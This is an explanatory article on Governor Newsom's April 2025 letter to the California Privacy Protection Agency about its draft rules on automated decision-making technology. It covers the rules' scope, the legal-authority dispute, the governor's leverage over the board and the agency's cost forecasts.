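# Governor Newsom's April 2025 letter on California's automated decision-making rules

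## What rules was California's privacy agency drafting?

In April 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) about its draft rules on automated decisions. The rules dealt with software that helps a company decide whom to hire, whom to lend to or which advertisement to show. They would have given Californians advance notice of such software and the right to refuse it and to have its results explained. Newsom warned that the rules could be costly and go beyond the agency's mandate. The board adopted a narrower version that July, and CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for the duties on automated decisions. The two main texts in the dispute are the law that required the agency to write rules and the draft it published in November 2024.

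### The law and the agency

The law is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018. The Legislature passed it in response to a citizens' ballot measure for which more than 629,000 voters had signed petitions. According to CPPA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the act took effect in 2020 and gave people the right to know what personal information a business has collected about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. A business may not punish anyone for using these rights. Government bodies and many nonprofits fall outside the act.

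In November 2020 voters passed Proposition 24, which expanded the CCPA. (*Laws and regulations*, a page by the privacy agency, now also called CalPrivacy, confirms the year; a coalition letter of April 2025 incorrectly gives 2022.) The measure's text, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), says that legislators considered many amendments to the CCPA in 2019, some of which would have weakened it badly. The measure added new rights, including rights to correct false information and to limit the use of sensitive information such as health data.

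It also created the agency, with power to write rules under the CCPA and to fine violators up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or knowingly involves a child under 16. A board of five runs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members must stay free of outside influence and "neither seek nor take instructions from another", but they serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. They therefore may not take instructions from a governor's letter, though the governor can remove the two members he appoints.

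The Attorney General wrote the first CCPA rules, and the agency took over the job in 2022. According to CPPA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the document in which the agency justifies its draft, section 1798.185 of the Civil Code directs it to write rules on 22 topics. One of them is automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The whole instruction on ADMT runs to 54 words. The agency must issue rules "governing access and opt-out rights with respect to businesses' use" of the technology, "including profiling". When a person asks for access, the business has to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that person. (The ballot text numbers this paragraph 16, while the agency's papers of 2024 cite it as 15.)

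The instruction does not define ADMT, which is the agency's stated reason for writing a definition. It also does not list the decisions covered, specify how much human involvement would make a decision no longer automated, or include any exceptions. The measure does set a general aim for all the rules, "strengthening consumer privacy while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", parts of which could appeal to each side.

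The paragraph just before it covers businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security. They must submit regular risk assessments that weigh the benefits of the use against the risks to the people concerned. This paragraph has a more explicit goal, which is to restrict or prohibit a use whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits.

### What counted as an automated decision

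By November 2024 the agency had already narrowed its draft rules once. The 2023 version covered any system that facilitated human decisions even "in part", according to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. Mondaq's *Fasten Your Seatbelts* reports that the board voted 4–1 on November 8, 2024 to start formal rulemaking on a narrower text. The agency published that text two weeks later as CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024). The 142-page document also includes rules on yearly cybersecurity audits for businesses that handle personal information on a large scale.

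Under the draft, a technology counted as ADMT if it worked on personal information and its calculations carried out a decision, took the place of human decision-making, or helped it along enough to "substantially facilitate" it. A program that rejects loan applications without human review does the first two. The third caused most of the trouble. A tool substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor" in deciding, and the draft's example was a score that a human reviewer treats as "a primary factor". Those phrases don't obviously mean the same thing, since a manager might weigh four key factors in a promotion, and it is hard to see how all four could be primary.

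The CPPA defended the third part of the definition by arguing that software which weighs heavily in a human decision helps drive it, and that this reliance can harm people even when a human signs off. That seems right as far as it goes, since a rule that stopped applying whenever a human signed off would be easy to avoid. But this part also broadened the definition. Debevoise's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025), a law firm's summary, singled it out as the feature that made the definition wider than those of other regulators.

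The draft exempted everyday tools such as spellcheckers, calculators, firewalls and spreadsheets, unless someone used them to make or substantially facilitate a decision. For example, a company is using ADMT if it runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common, then promotes the junior staff who share those traits, because the calculation replaces human judgment. A manager who only uses a spreadsheet to calculate each junior employee's final score from colleagues' ratings is not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet merely organizes judgments that people have already made.

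Under the draft definition, ADMT also "includes profiling", a phrase the agency took from its mandate. The draft defined profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by predicting their performance at work, health, interests, reliability or movements. Including profiling had large effects because the rules could then reach software that sorts people into groups, even where no one would ordinarily speak of a "decision" about them.

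### Which uses brought duties

Owning ADMT brought no duties under the ADMT rules. They attached to particular uses, beginning with the "significant decision", one that gives or denies a person any of the following:

- financial or lending services, housing or insurance
- a place in education, a degree or certificate, or a suspension or expulsion
- work, which covers hiring, promotion and dismissal but also pay, bonuses and the allocation of tasks
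- healthcare
- criminal justice services such as the posting of bail bonds
- essential goods such as groceries, medicine and fuel

In the draft, "consumer" refers to the person affected and includes employees, contractors, students and job applicants, not only shoppers. A ride-hailing company that used software to assign rides and set drivers' fares was therefore making significant decisions about its drivers.

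The draft's next category was "extensive profiling", which had three forms. The first was profiling workers, students or applicants through systematic observation, meaning methodical and regular or continuous watching by video, location tracker or similar means. The second was profiling people in the same way in a place open to the public. One of the draft's examples is a grocery chain that follows shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi to learn how they move through its stores. The third was profiling for behavioral advertising, which counted even without systematic observation.

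The remaining trigger was using people's personal information to train ADMT. It applied if the resulting system was capable of making significant decisions, establishing someone's identity, identifying or profiling people by their bodies or voices, or generating deepfakes, regardless of what its developer intended. For risk assessments, the draft also covered training AI that could be used to operate generative models, such as large language models.

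### What a business had to do

Under the draft, a business with a covered use had to show people a prominent notice before the software processed their information. The notice had to state the specific purpose, and the draft expressly ruled out phrases like "to improve our services". It also had to include instructions for opting out and for requesting an explanation. For every covered use except training, it had to describe in plain language the software's logic, the main parameters behind its output, how the business planned to use that output and the role of any human involved. The business could put these details on a linked page.

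The right to opt out let a person tell a business not to use the technology on them. A business had to offer at least two ways to opt out, and an online business needed a link titled "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology". A cookie banner was not enough by itself. If the request came after processing had begun, the business had 15 business days to stop, and it had to pass the instruction on to its service providers. It had to wait 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

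Exceptions considerably limited this right. A business could refuse an opt-out if it needed the software solely for security, fraud prevention or physical safety. For any significant decision, it could instead offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. Employers and schools could also refuse opt-outs from tools they used only to judge ability or performance, or to allocate work and pay, if they had checked that the tools worked as intended and did not discriminate. For behavioral advertising and training, businesses had to honor opt-outs "in all circumstances".

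Under the draft, a shopper could always refuse the software that chose their advertisements, but a job applicant might have no way to refuse the software that screened them. There is a practical case for this difference, since an employer would struggle to run two hiring systems side by side, while a shop can easily show a generic advertisement. Still, it is a little odd that the right to refuse was strongest where the stakes for the individual were arguably lowest.

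The draft also gave people a right to an explanation, which it called a right to "access ADMT". If a person asked and the business could verify their identity, the business would have to tell them what the software had produced about them, how the business had used it, what role a human had played, and how the logic and main parameters applied to their case. The business would also have to tell people about this right within 15 business days of certain bad outcomes, including dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, and the refusal of a loan or a home. It would not have to tell rejected job applicants about the right, although they could still ask for an explanation.

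The duties did not fall evenly on every use:

| Use | Notice before use | Opt-out | Explanation on request | Risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant decisions | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling at work or in education | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling in public places | Yes | Yes, except for security, fraud prevention and safety | Yes | Yes |
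| Behavioral advertising | Yes | Always | Yes | Yes |
| Training ADMT for the listed uses | Yes | Always | No | Yes |
| Training generative models, as such | No | No | No | Yes |

The risk assessment requirement applied most widely, because it also covered businesses that sold personal information or processed sensitive information, with or without ADMT. Before starting, a business had to write an assessment that stated the purpose, the minimum information needed, how long it would keep the information and roughly how many people were involved. The assessment also had to list the benefits, including the expected profit where the business could estimate one, and weigh them against specific harms and the safeguards planned for each. If the privacy risks outweighed the benefits, the business could not go ahead under the draft. Businesses had to review each assessment at least every three years,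 send the agency abridged versions, and provide the full text within 10 business days if the agency or the Attorney General asked. They had 24 months to complete assessments for uses already under way.

### A shop and its own website

For example, an online outdoor gear shop might be large enough for the CCPA to apply but neither buy nor sell data. After a customer looks at hiking boots on three visits in a month, the shop's software labels them a "likely camper" and shows them tents on the fourth visit.

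The draft's definition of behavioral advertising covered advertising based on a person's activity "within the business's own distinctly-branded websites" as well as activity across different companies. The CPPA explained that it had modeled the definition on a term already in the CCPA, "cross-context behavioral advertising", which refers to advertisements that draw on a person's activity at other businesses. The agency treated this as one type of behavioral advertising.

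The shop would have had to tell the customer about the software before using it and provide the opt-out link. If the customer clicked the link, the shop would have had to stop showing them tents. It could not have avoided offering the opt-out by providing a human appeal or proving that its predictions were accurate. After an opt-out, it also could "neither use nor retain" the information the software had already processed. Read literally, this covers the browsing history as well as the "likely camper" label. A customer who did not opt out could have asked which group the software had put them in and why. The shop would also have needed a risk assessment on file for all of this.

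The draft would have let the shop advertise without these duties if it used only "nonpersonalized advertising". The CCPA's definition of that term, reprinted in CPPA (2024), covers advertising that draws only on a person's current interaction with the business and does not use their precise location. The shop also could not build a profile from the information, pass it to a third party or change what the customer saw on later visits. It could have shown an ad for socks to a customer looking at boots without taking on the duties, but showing an ad for tents because the customer had looked at boots the week before would have triggered them.

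CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, told the agency that the draft exceeded the agency's authority. In the final rules, the duties for automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply only to significant decisions, so they don't cover the shop's tents.

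## What did Newsom's letter say, and what force did it have?

Newsom sent his letter to the agency's five board members on Wednesday, April 23, 2025, and the public learned of it from the press. Tyler Katzenberger's *Echoing Big Tech, Newsom warns privacy watchdog on AI* (Politico, 2025) published extracts within a day, and KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* followed on April 25 with a link to the full text. The formal comment period had ended nine weeks before the letter, and on April 4 the board had told its staff to start narrowing the November 2024 draft that Newsom objected to.

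### What Newsom wrote

Newsom mainly objected to the rules' effects, warning of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs". KQED ended its quotation there, so the sentence reads like a general worry about compliance costs. Politico's fuller version adds that the costs "threaten California's enduring dominance in technological innovation". Newsom doesn't name any of the unintended consequences or estimate the costs in either article, although the agency's own analysis had forecast first-year costs in the billions of dollars.

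The same sentence begins "As my office has relayed to Agency staff over the last year", which dates the governor's private objections to roughly the spring of 2024, months before the board opened formal rulemaking. The staff who prepared the November draft had presumably heard at least some of them. They may have already made concessions to his office, or they may have gone ahead anyway; the clause is consistent with both. In April 2025 Newsom took his objections directly to the board.

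He also wrote that California "is home to over half of the world's top artificial intelligence companies" and so had a "unique responsibility" to lead in the industry's safe advancement. The California Governor's Office (2025) had used almost the same words on March 18, when it announced a draft report by academics on guardrails for the most advanced AI models. The argument fits the draft rules a little loosely, because most of the duties fell on companies that use software to make decisions, such as employers, lenders and landlords, and few of those are AI companies. The provisions on training bore most directly on AI developers.

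Newsom's most specific comment was about those provisions. According to Katzenberger, he was "pleased" that the board had asked staff earlier in April to take generative AI tools out of the proposed opt-out and risk assessment requirements. The board had already made that decision, but his praise gave members a reason not to reverse it.

Newsom said he agreed with a bipartisan group of 18 legislators about the agency's authority. In their February 19 letter, California Legislature (2025), the legislators denied that the agency could regulate any kind of AI. CalChamber had drafted that letter, according to the lead signer's account in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). Newsom put his position more mildly than the legislators did, writing that the agency could issue the rules that Proposition 24 calls for "without venturing into areas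 beyond its mandate".

In that sentence, Newsom accepts that the agency had to write some rules on automated decisions and implies that the draft went too far. But neither the sentence nor Proposition 24's short instruction on ADMT defines the limits of the agency's mandate. The news site CalMatters interpreted the letter more strongly. Its report, which also ran as LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, described Newsom as siding with those who thought the agency had exceeded its powers and backing the plan to weaken the draft.

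Newsom thanked the board for working with his administration and the Legislature toward "clear and implementable guidelines that allow regulated entities to innovate responsibly", and said his team would "continue engaging with Agency staff". So he was asking for narrower and cheaper rules. In the passages that KQED and Politico published, he did not propose wording, pick out a duty to delete or set a deadline. The board could have claimed to have met his request by removing only the provisions on generative AI, or by also removing those on behavioral advertising and the profiling of workers.

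This made it easy to disagree later about whether the board had listened. After the July vote, CalChamber complained that the board had apparently ignored the governor's requests. A week later, Geoghegan (2025) wrote from the other side, in *Californians Deserve Better than Newsom's 'DOGE but Better'*, that the agency and the governor had both given in to the technology industry.

### The agency's reply

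Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, responded politely without committing the agency to anything. He told Politico that the agency appreciated the letter and Newsom's "engagement on this important issue". He wrote to KQED that the board and staff "continue to refine the draft regulations" and would discuss them again on May 1.

Kemp was new to the job. The board had chosen him by four votes to one, according to CPPA's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). He was a technology entrepreneur who had volunteered full-time on the campaign for Proposition 24, according to his CalPrivacy biography. He could not have promised much more than he did, because the board can delegate many tasks to its executive director but must keep the power to make rules, under CPPA's *Board Handbook* (2024). Newsom's continued contact with staff was limited in the same way, because staff could redraft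 the text but only the board could adopt it.

KQED called the letter "unusual", Politico called it "rare", and the law firm Fisher Phillips described it as an unusual move. None of them fully explained why. Katzenberger presented it as the latest of several cases in which Newsom had opposed regulations he thought would hurt the state's technology industry, so the unusual part was probably the form. Governors mostly shape this kind of policy by signing or vetoing bills, but Newsom wrote directly to the members of an independent board about rules they were still revising.

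### The governor's powers over the agency

The letter was not binding, and the board could have adopted the November draft unchanged. Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that month in a CalMatters commentary, *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads* (2025), that the agency did not have to listen to the governor. But Newsom did have some indirect leverage through appointments, money and the state's review of new regulations.

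One of the two members Newsom appoints and can remove was Jennifer Urban, whom he had made chair in 2021. The other was almost certainly Jeffrey Worthe. CPPA's *Meeting of California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025), a transcript from that September, lists Worthe as an outgoing member and also lists Jill Hamer, whom Newsom had appointed in August. Other officials had chosen Drew Liebert, Alastair Mactaggart and Brandie Nonnecke.

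Newsom's appointees held only two of the five votes, and he could not count on both. Katzenberger described Urban, the chair Newsom had appointed, as a supporter of strong safeguards, which put the chair at odds with the governor. Mactaggart, who argued that strict rules would expose the agency to legal threats, was among the members closest to Newsom's view but was not his appointee.

Newsom could have replaced Urban, but neither KQED nor Politico reported any threat to do so. Still, board members had a recent reminder that their seats were not secure. Vinhcent Le, who had led the drafting of the rules on automated decisions, had left the board in the preceding months, in what Kloczko called a "very questionable dismissal".

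Newsom had only partial control over the agency's funding. Proposition 24 guarantees the agency $10 million a year from the state's general fund, adjusted for the cost of living, under section 1798.199.95 of the California Civil Code. The spending remains subject to normal administrative review, but a governor would find it hard to deprive the agency of money over one set of rules.

To grow, however, the agency has to request money through the state budget. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists a budget of about $15.8 million and 54 positions, up from $12.8 million and just over 40 employees. When the letter arrived, three further requests were pending in the Legislature, for facilities, enforcement and a platform where people can tell data brokers to delete their information. The platform request was for $2.477 million in the first year, according to CPPA's *Data Broker Deletion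 Request Opt-Out Platform* (2025).

Newsom had included all three in his own proposed budget. On May 1, eight days after the letter, Kemp told the board he was optimistic about their approval, which suggests the agency didn't expect punishment. Still, a board that hopes to keep growing has reason to stay on good terms with the governor, and it's hard to measure how much that influenced anyone.

Finally, the rules needed approval from the Office of Administrative Law, the state office that checks new regulations against legal standards. The governor appoints its director. The board had until November 2025 to submit its final package, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). One of the office's standards is "authority", which the Government Code defines as a provision of law that permits or obliges an agency to adopt a rule. The 18 legislators had cited that definition, and Newsom's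 phrase "beyond its mandate" relates to the same standard. A cautious board might have taken the phrase as a warning that the rules could fail review, but the standard is a legal one, and the governor's opinion does not change the law that voters enacted.

### His record on privacy and AI

Newsom had been an ally of the agency. In February 2023 he, Attorney General Rob Bonta and the CPPA wrote jointly to Congress about a federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. They opposed its preemption clause, which would have let the federal law override California's stronger one. They argued that a national law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Newsom said that California had coupled new digital technology with stronger consumer protections, and that the rest of the country should follow. Later that year he signed SB 362, which required the data broker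 platform and added to the agency's work.

In September 2024 Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days. The California Governor's Office (2024) also listed AB 1008, which clarifies that personal information under the CCPA includes information stored by AI systems. This is in slight tension with his agreement with legislators who said the agency had no authority over AI. The two positions are compatible because protecting the data inside an AI system is different from regulating the decisions it helps to make, though the distinction is narrow.

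That same month he vetoed two bills that would have imposed new requirements on technology companies. One of them, AB 3048, would have required browsers and phone operating systems to include a setting that lets people tell businesses not to sell or share their information. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said he shared the aim of better privacy but objected to a mandate on operating system makers, because no major phone system offered such a setting and he thought developers should address design questions before regulators did.

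The other bill, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophic risks from AI. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) says the bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt certain safeguards, and would have created a state board to oversee such models. Newsom pointed out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data. In a passage that the advertising trade body 4A's quoted, he wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

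By that reasoning, Newsom might have been expected to like the core of the privacy agency's draft, which covered significant decisions regardless of model size. The same reasoning is an argument against the draft's wider reach, especially its duties for behavioral advertising. Newsom did not draw this distinction in the published passages of his letter, but it would reconcile the letter with the veto.

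Newsom later accepted revised versions of both ideas he had vetoed. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, an AI safety law by Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047. Fortune (2025) reports that it covers the reporting of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. In October he signed AB 566, a new opt-out bill sponsored by the privacy agency. The bill covered both browsers and phone operating systems when Kemp described it to the board in May. According to National Law Review's *CalPrivacy Wrapped* (2025), the signed law applies to companies that make browsers, so the part Newsom had objected to in 2024 was gone. If he approached the agency's rules in the same way, he wanted fewer duties and would have accepted much of what remained.

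## Were the objections about legal authority and cost sound?

The 18 legislators and the California Chamber of Commerce argued Newsom's two objections more fully than he did, and the best-known cost figures came from the agency's own economic analysis. Both objections had some merit. But the legal one was much stronger against the duties on advertising and AI training than against those on hiring or lending, and well over half of the forecast first-year costs came from cybersecurity audits, which have little to do with automated decisions.

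### Could a privacy agency regulate AI?

In Members of the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), 14 Assembly members and four senators argued that no provision of law let the agency regulate AI, as the Government Code's standard of authority requires, because Proposition 24 does not mention AI and the Legislature had not given the agency power over it since. They added that they had debated many AI bills in 2024, on subjects from copyright to discrimination, and that the agency should work with them and the governor instead of acting alone.

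The objectors were right about the text of Proposition 24, but their conclusion doesn't follow. The CCPA governs what businesses do with personal information, whatever tools they use. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency*, a position paper updated in March 2025, describes the act as "technology-neutral". Such a law doesn't need to mention AI to cover a company that feeds job applications into an AI system. Jake Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, similarly told KQED that AI rules are part of privacy law because they govern people's control over information about them.

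The Chamber made a better version of the argument. It said that power over personal information inside AI systems does not bring power over AI in general. If it did, the Chamber said, the agency could also claim authority over the Department of Motor Vehicles, all cars and the state's highways, since driving records and roadside surveillance can involve personal information. The example is odd because the CCPA doesn't apply to government bodies, but the point is fair. The agency could not use a privacy law to regulate how companies design AI systems for every purpose.

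Little of the November 2024 draft did that, because its duties depended on the use of personal information. The closest parts were probably a requirement to evaluate software that identifies or profiles people by their physical traits, and a requirement that some AI suppliers give their business customers information for risk assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency later deleted the first and narrowed the second, according to its official explanation of the final rules, the *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

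AB 1008, the 2024 bill on personal information stored in AI systems, had also taken effect on January 1, 2025, seven weeks before the legislators wrote. The bill gave the agency no general power over AI, and the agency said it did not affect the substance of the rules. But it makes it harder to argue that AI lies entirely outside the act. The agency eventually removed the term "artificial intelligence" from its rules, but maintained that the rules may apply to personal information processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not".

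The legislators' other complaint was about who should make AI policy. Twenty-eight labor, consumer and civil liberties groups and three academics answered it in an April 15 letter, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center signed and published (EPIC, 2025). The signers argued that voters had already decided the matter by telling the agency to write these rules. They also pointed out that many of the business groups urging the agency to defer to the Legislature were opposing bills on automated decisions there. This opposition is a good reason to doubt that those groups simply wanted a different body to regulate, but it doesn't show how far the agency's authority extends.

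The coalition was less fair to the legislators. It quoted their request that the agency "redraft all" of its regulations and read this as a demand to start from scratch. The legislators had asked for a redraft that would minimize costs, and for ADMT rules that kept to the specific issue in the statute. They and the Chamber therefore both accepted that the agency had to write some ADMT rules. EPIC (2025), in its own May statement, also described the rules as "directed by" the CCPA. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, had gone further in November 2024, saying that the agency had no choice and had already faced a lawsuit for being late. The original deadline for the rules was July 1, 2022.

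### Significant decisions, advertising and training

The statute plainly requires some ADMT rules, but it is less clear which parts of the draft it supports. The Chamber stressed that voters had authorized rules on "access and opt-out rights" regarding businesses' use of ADMT, which is narrower than authority to regulate the technology. Consumer Watchdog quoted the same words as granting broad authority, and Snow called the agency's authority "really broad".

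Even the Chamber's narrow reading of the law gives the agency authority to regulate software that makes significant decisions. If a bank uses software to decide on a loan, the applicant's right to refuse the software is an opt-out right, and the right to learn how it reached its result is an access right. Requiring notice before use goes slightly further, but people can hardly refuse software they don't know about. The agency's authority is less clear for tools that only advise a human. It had to draw a line somewhere, but one can reasonably doubt that a score counts as automated decision-making when a manager treats it as one key factor.

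The agency later limited the definition to decisions made without human involvement. In its statement of reasons, it said the change was meant to simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions, and it reserved the right to revisit the definition. It didn't admit that the broader version was unlawful, but an agency expecting lawsuits would have little reason to do so.

The Chamber's case was strongest on behavioral advertising. Proposition 24 gave people the right to opt out of the "sharing" of their personal information for cross-context behavioral advertising, which relies on tracking people across different businesses. It did not create a similar right against a shop that advertises to its own customers. The draft would have removed this limit, which voters had approved as part of the proposition.

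The agency would probably have struggled to defend the advertising opt-out in court, although the board dropped it before any court ruled on it. The agency could have argued that the ADMT instruction covers "profiling", and that software profiles customers when it guesses their interests in order to choose advertisements. But if those general words already reached a shop's own advertising, voters had little need for the narrower right. Courts often let a specific provision limit a general one for this reason.

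The agency had a better argument for requiring risk assessments of the same advertising. That duty comes from a separate instruction, which applies when a use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy. It does not distinguish between a company's own advertising and anyone else's. The Chamber complained that the draft gave too little weight to significant risk and to the size and complexity of each business. Even if that is right, the complaint concerns which advertisers to cover, and the agency could still cover some.

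The draft's right to opt out of training stretched the statute, which gives people rights over a business's "use" of ADMT. Training is a step in building ADMT, and a company might train a hiring tool on a customer's data without ever using the tool on that customer. The opt-out was even harder to fit within the statute because it depended on what a system could do, not on what its developer planned. Requiring a risk assessment for training seems much easier to justify, because training processes personal information and can put it at risk. The final rules kept that requirement but narrowed it to depend on the developer's intent.

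The Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether agencies have authority for their rules, approved the final version in September 2025. Its approval is some evidence that the board had authority to regulate significant decisions and to require risk assessments of training. It isn't evidence about the opt-outs from advertising and training, because the board had already removed them.

### The threat of lawsuits and the loss of Vinhcent Le

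Board member Alastair Mactaggart's criticism was awkward for the agency because, according to CalPrivacy, he had written and sponsored Proposition 24. He had cast the only vote against starting formal rulemaking. At the board's April 4, 2025, meeting, he argued that the draft went beyond privacy and tried to regulate AI, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) quotes his warning that if the rules passed, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties".

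He had grounds for expecting this. Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California Privacy Agency over AI, data rules* (2025) reports that several speakers at a February 19 hearing said opponents would sue if the agency adopted the rules unchanged. Mactaggart worried that lawsuits could overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork, and that technology companies might persuade Congress to replace California's protections with weaker federal ones. Daily Journal's *California Privacy Board warned of lawsuits over ADMT rules* (2025) reports that he urged the board to pause.

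The threat to sue was credible, but that did not make the legal case strong. Mactaggart wrote Proposition 24, so his view of its meaning deserves some weight, but voters enacted the text, not his later understanding of it. A pause also carried legal risk, because the agency had already faced a lawsuit over its delay. The warning was a better reason to drop the provisions most likely to lose in court, probably the opt-outs from advertising and training.

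WSGR Data Advisor's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) describes Mactaggart as emphasizing the concerns in an unusually large volume of public comments, 630 in all. But roughly two-thirds of the comments supported the ADMT rules he wanted to pause. According to staff figures in the meeting's transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), about 430 came from a letter-writing campaign in favor of the rules, about 165 from industry groups and similar organizations, and 13 from civil society groups. Form letters add little to a legal debate, and a court would care more about the detailed objections.

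By April the board had also lost Vinhcent Le. The coalition's letter said that Le had been "unceremoniously removed" in January and listed this among the pressures on the agency. It did not name who made the decision, but the appointments suggest it was Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. The Speaker fills only one of the board's five seats, and Newsom had no formal say in it. An earlier Speaker, Anthony Rendon, appointed Le in 2021, according to CalChamber Alert's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021). Rivas later appointed Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*.

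Le appears as a board member in the transcript of the January 27 meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), but the legislators addressed their February 19 letter to Nonnecke. If the coalition had the month right, the change came in the last days of January.

Rivas's motive is much less clear. Replacing Le with Nonnecke removed a strong supporter of the draft, but she was not an obvious opponent of it. She did not answer the roll call on April 4, when the board began to narrow the rules, so her arrival doesn't explain that decision. LAist reports that in May she said she worried companies would be "writing the exam by which they're graded" if they were left to define a good risk assessment.

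Le had also been open to changing parts of the draft. In November 2024 he asked what would happen if the board removed behavioral advertising before formal rulemaking began. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, replied that staff would have to update the economic analysis, among other documents. The Chamber cited this exchange as one reason the board went ahead with a draft it could have narrowed earlier.

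### What the cost figures measured

California requires a standardized economic analysis for any regulation with an expected impact above $50 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) explains how the agency did its analysis. The agency listed every duty that went beyond existing law, estimated how many businesses each one would affect, and multiplied the hours of work by the cost of labor. It assumed that costs in later years would be a fraction of the first year's. It then entered the costs and benefits into a model of the state's economy to forecast wider effects, including those on jobs.

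The agency counted 52,326 affected businesses and forecast $3.5 billion in direct first-year costs for the whole package of rules. The table breaks down that forecast and gives the agency's later ten-year estimate for the final rules.

| Part of the package | First-year cost, 2024 estimate | Share | Ten-year cost, final rules | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | 59% | $3.44 billion | 71% |
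| ADMT | $835 million | 24% | $448 million | 9% |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | 11% | $328 million | 7% |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | 6% | $621 million | 13% |

The ADMT rules caused most of the controversy but accounted for only about a quarter of the estimated $3.5 billion in first-year costs. That is still a lot of money, and the estimate for the ADMT rules was very uncertain, ranging from $358 million to $1.4 billion. But most of the total came from audits, which Proposition 24 itself requires to be annual. Anyone who cited the full figure against the ADMT rules overstated their cost by a factor of about four.

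Opponents also tended to misstate the costs after the first year. The legislators wrote that the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and $1.0 billion a year for the next ten, a total of $13.5 billion. The agency originally estimated $9.725 billion over ten years. The $1.0 billion therefore seems to be an average that already includes the first year, and the remaining nine years would average about $700 million.

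The legislators quoted the agency's forecast that 98,000 jobs would be lost in the first year, but not its forecast that 233,000 would be created by the tenth. In the earlier version that California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed, employment fell by up to 126,000 in 2030 and then rose by 241,000 by 2036. The legislators also warned that the rules could worsen a possible $2 billion state deficit in 2025, although the agency did not expect the rules to take effect until 2027.

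The forecast gains do little to justify the ADMT rules, however. The agency predicted benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years, all from audits and risk assessments reducing seven types of cybercrime. It also expected the package to reduce discrimination and give people more control over their information, but could not find reliable data to put a dollar value on these benefits. The ADMT rules may well have been worth their cost, but the agency's analysis can't show that, because it gives them a large cost and no measured benefit.

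There were also good reasons to doubt the long-run forecasts, which showed implausibly large effects for a set of privacy and security rules. The Department of Finance generally agreed with the method but asked the agency to explain why investment across the state would be nearly 36% higher by 2036. It also questioned the forecast that the state's economic output would rise to 46 times its tax revenue, from an average of about 16 times in recent years.

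The Chamber thought the analysis understated the rules' costs and overstated their benefits. It commissioned a review from Capitol Matrix Consulting (CMC), co-written by a former state finance director. CMC (2024) argued that the agency had assumed unrealistically low pay for auditors and employees, and calculated that raising pay rates by 30% would add more than $1 billion to the costs. It also said the agency had left out the main cost, the rules' continuing effect on business operations and productivity, especially from the ADMT provisions. According to the Chamber, the review also found an arithmetic error that inflated losses from cybercrime, and concluded that California would suffer a net economic loss.

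The point about productivity is reasonable, since a lender that must run a second process for people who opt out will bear costs beyond the paperwork. CMC conceded that such costs are harder to measure. But the benefits of the ADMT rules are also hard to measure, and a fair comparison would have to include both. Neither analysis shows whether the rules would have done more good than harm.

After narrowing the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency cut its estimate of their ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* (the state's standard Form 399) also gives the new total, rounded to $4.8 billion. Some of the reduction came from the agency's revised assumption that existing law already required businesses to do part of the security work it had counted as new. The agency also estimated that simpler requirements would make an audit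 25% quicker.

Two of the revised forecasts look strange. Expected first-year job losses fell only from 98,000 to 92,000, although the ten-year cost had halved. Expected ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the final rules phase in the audits more slowly. The agency attributed the increase to the cumulative reduction in cybercrime once the audits and risk assessments are fully in place. Even so, neither the job losses opponents quoted nor the benefits the agency quoted seem reliable enough to decide the argument.

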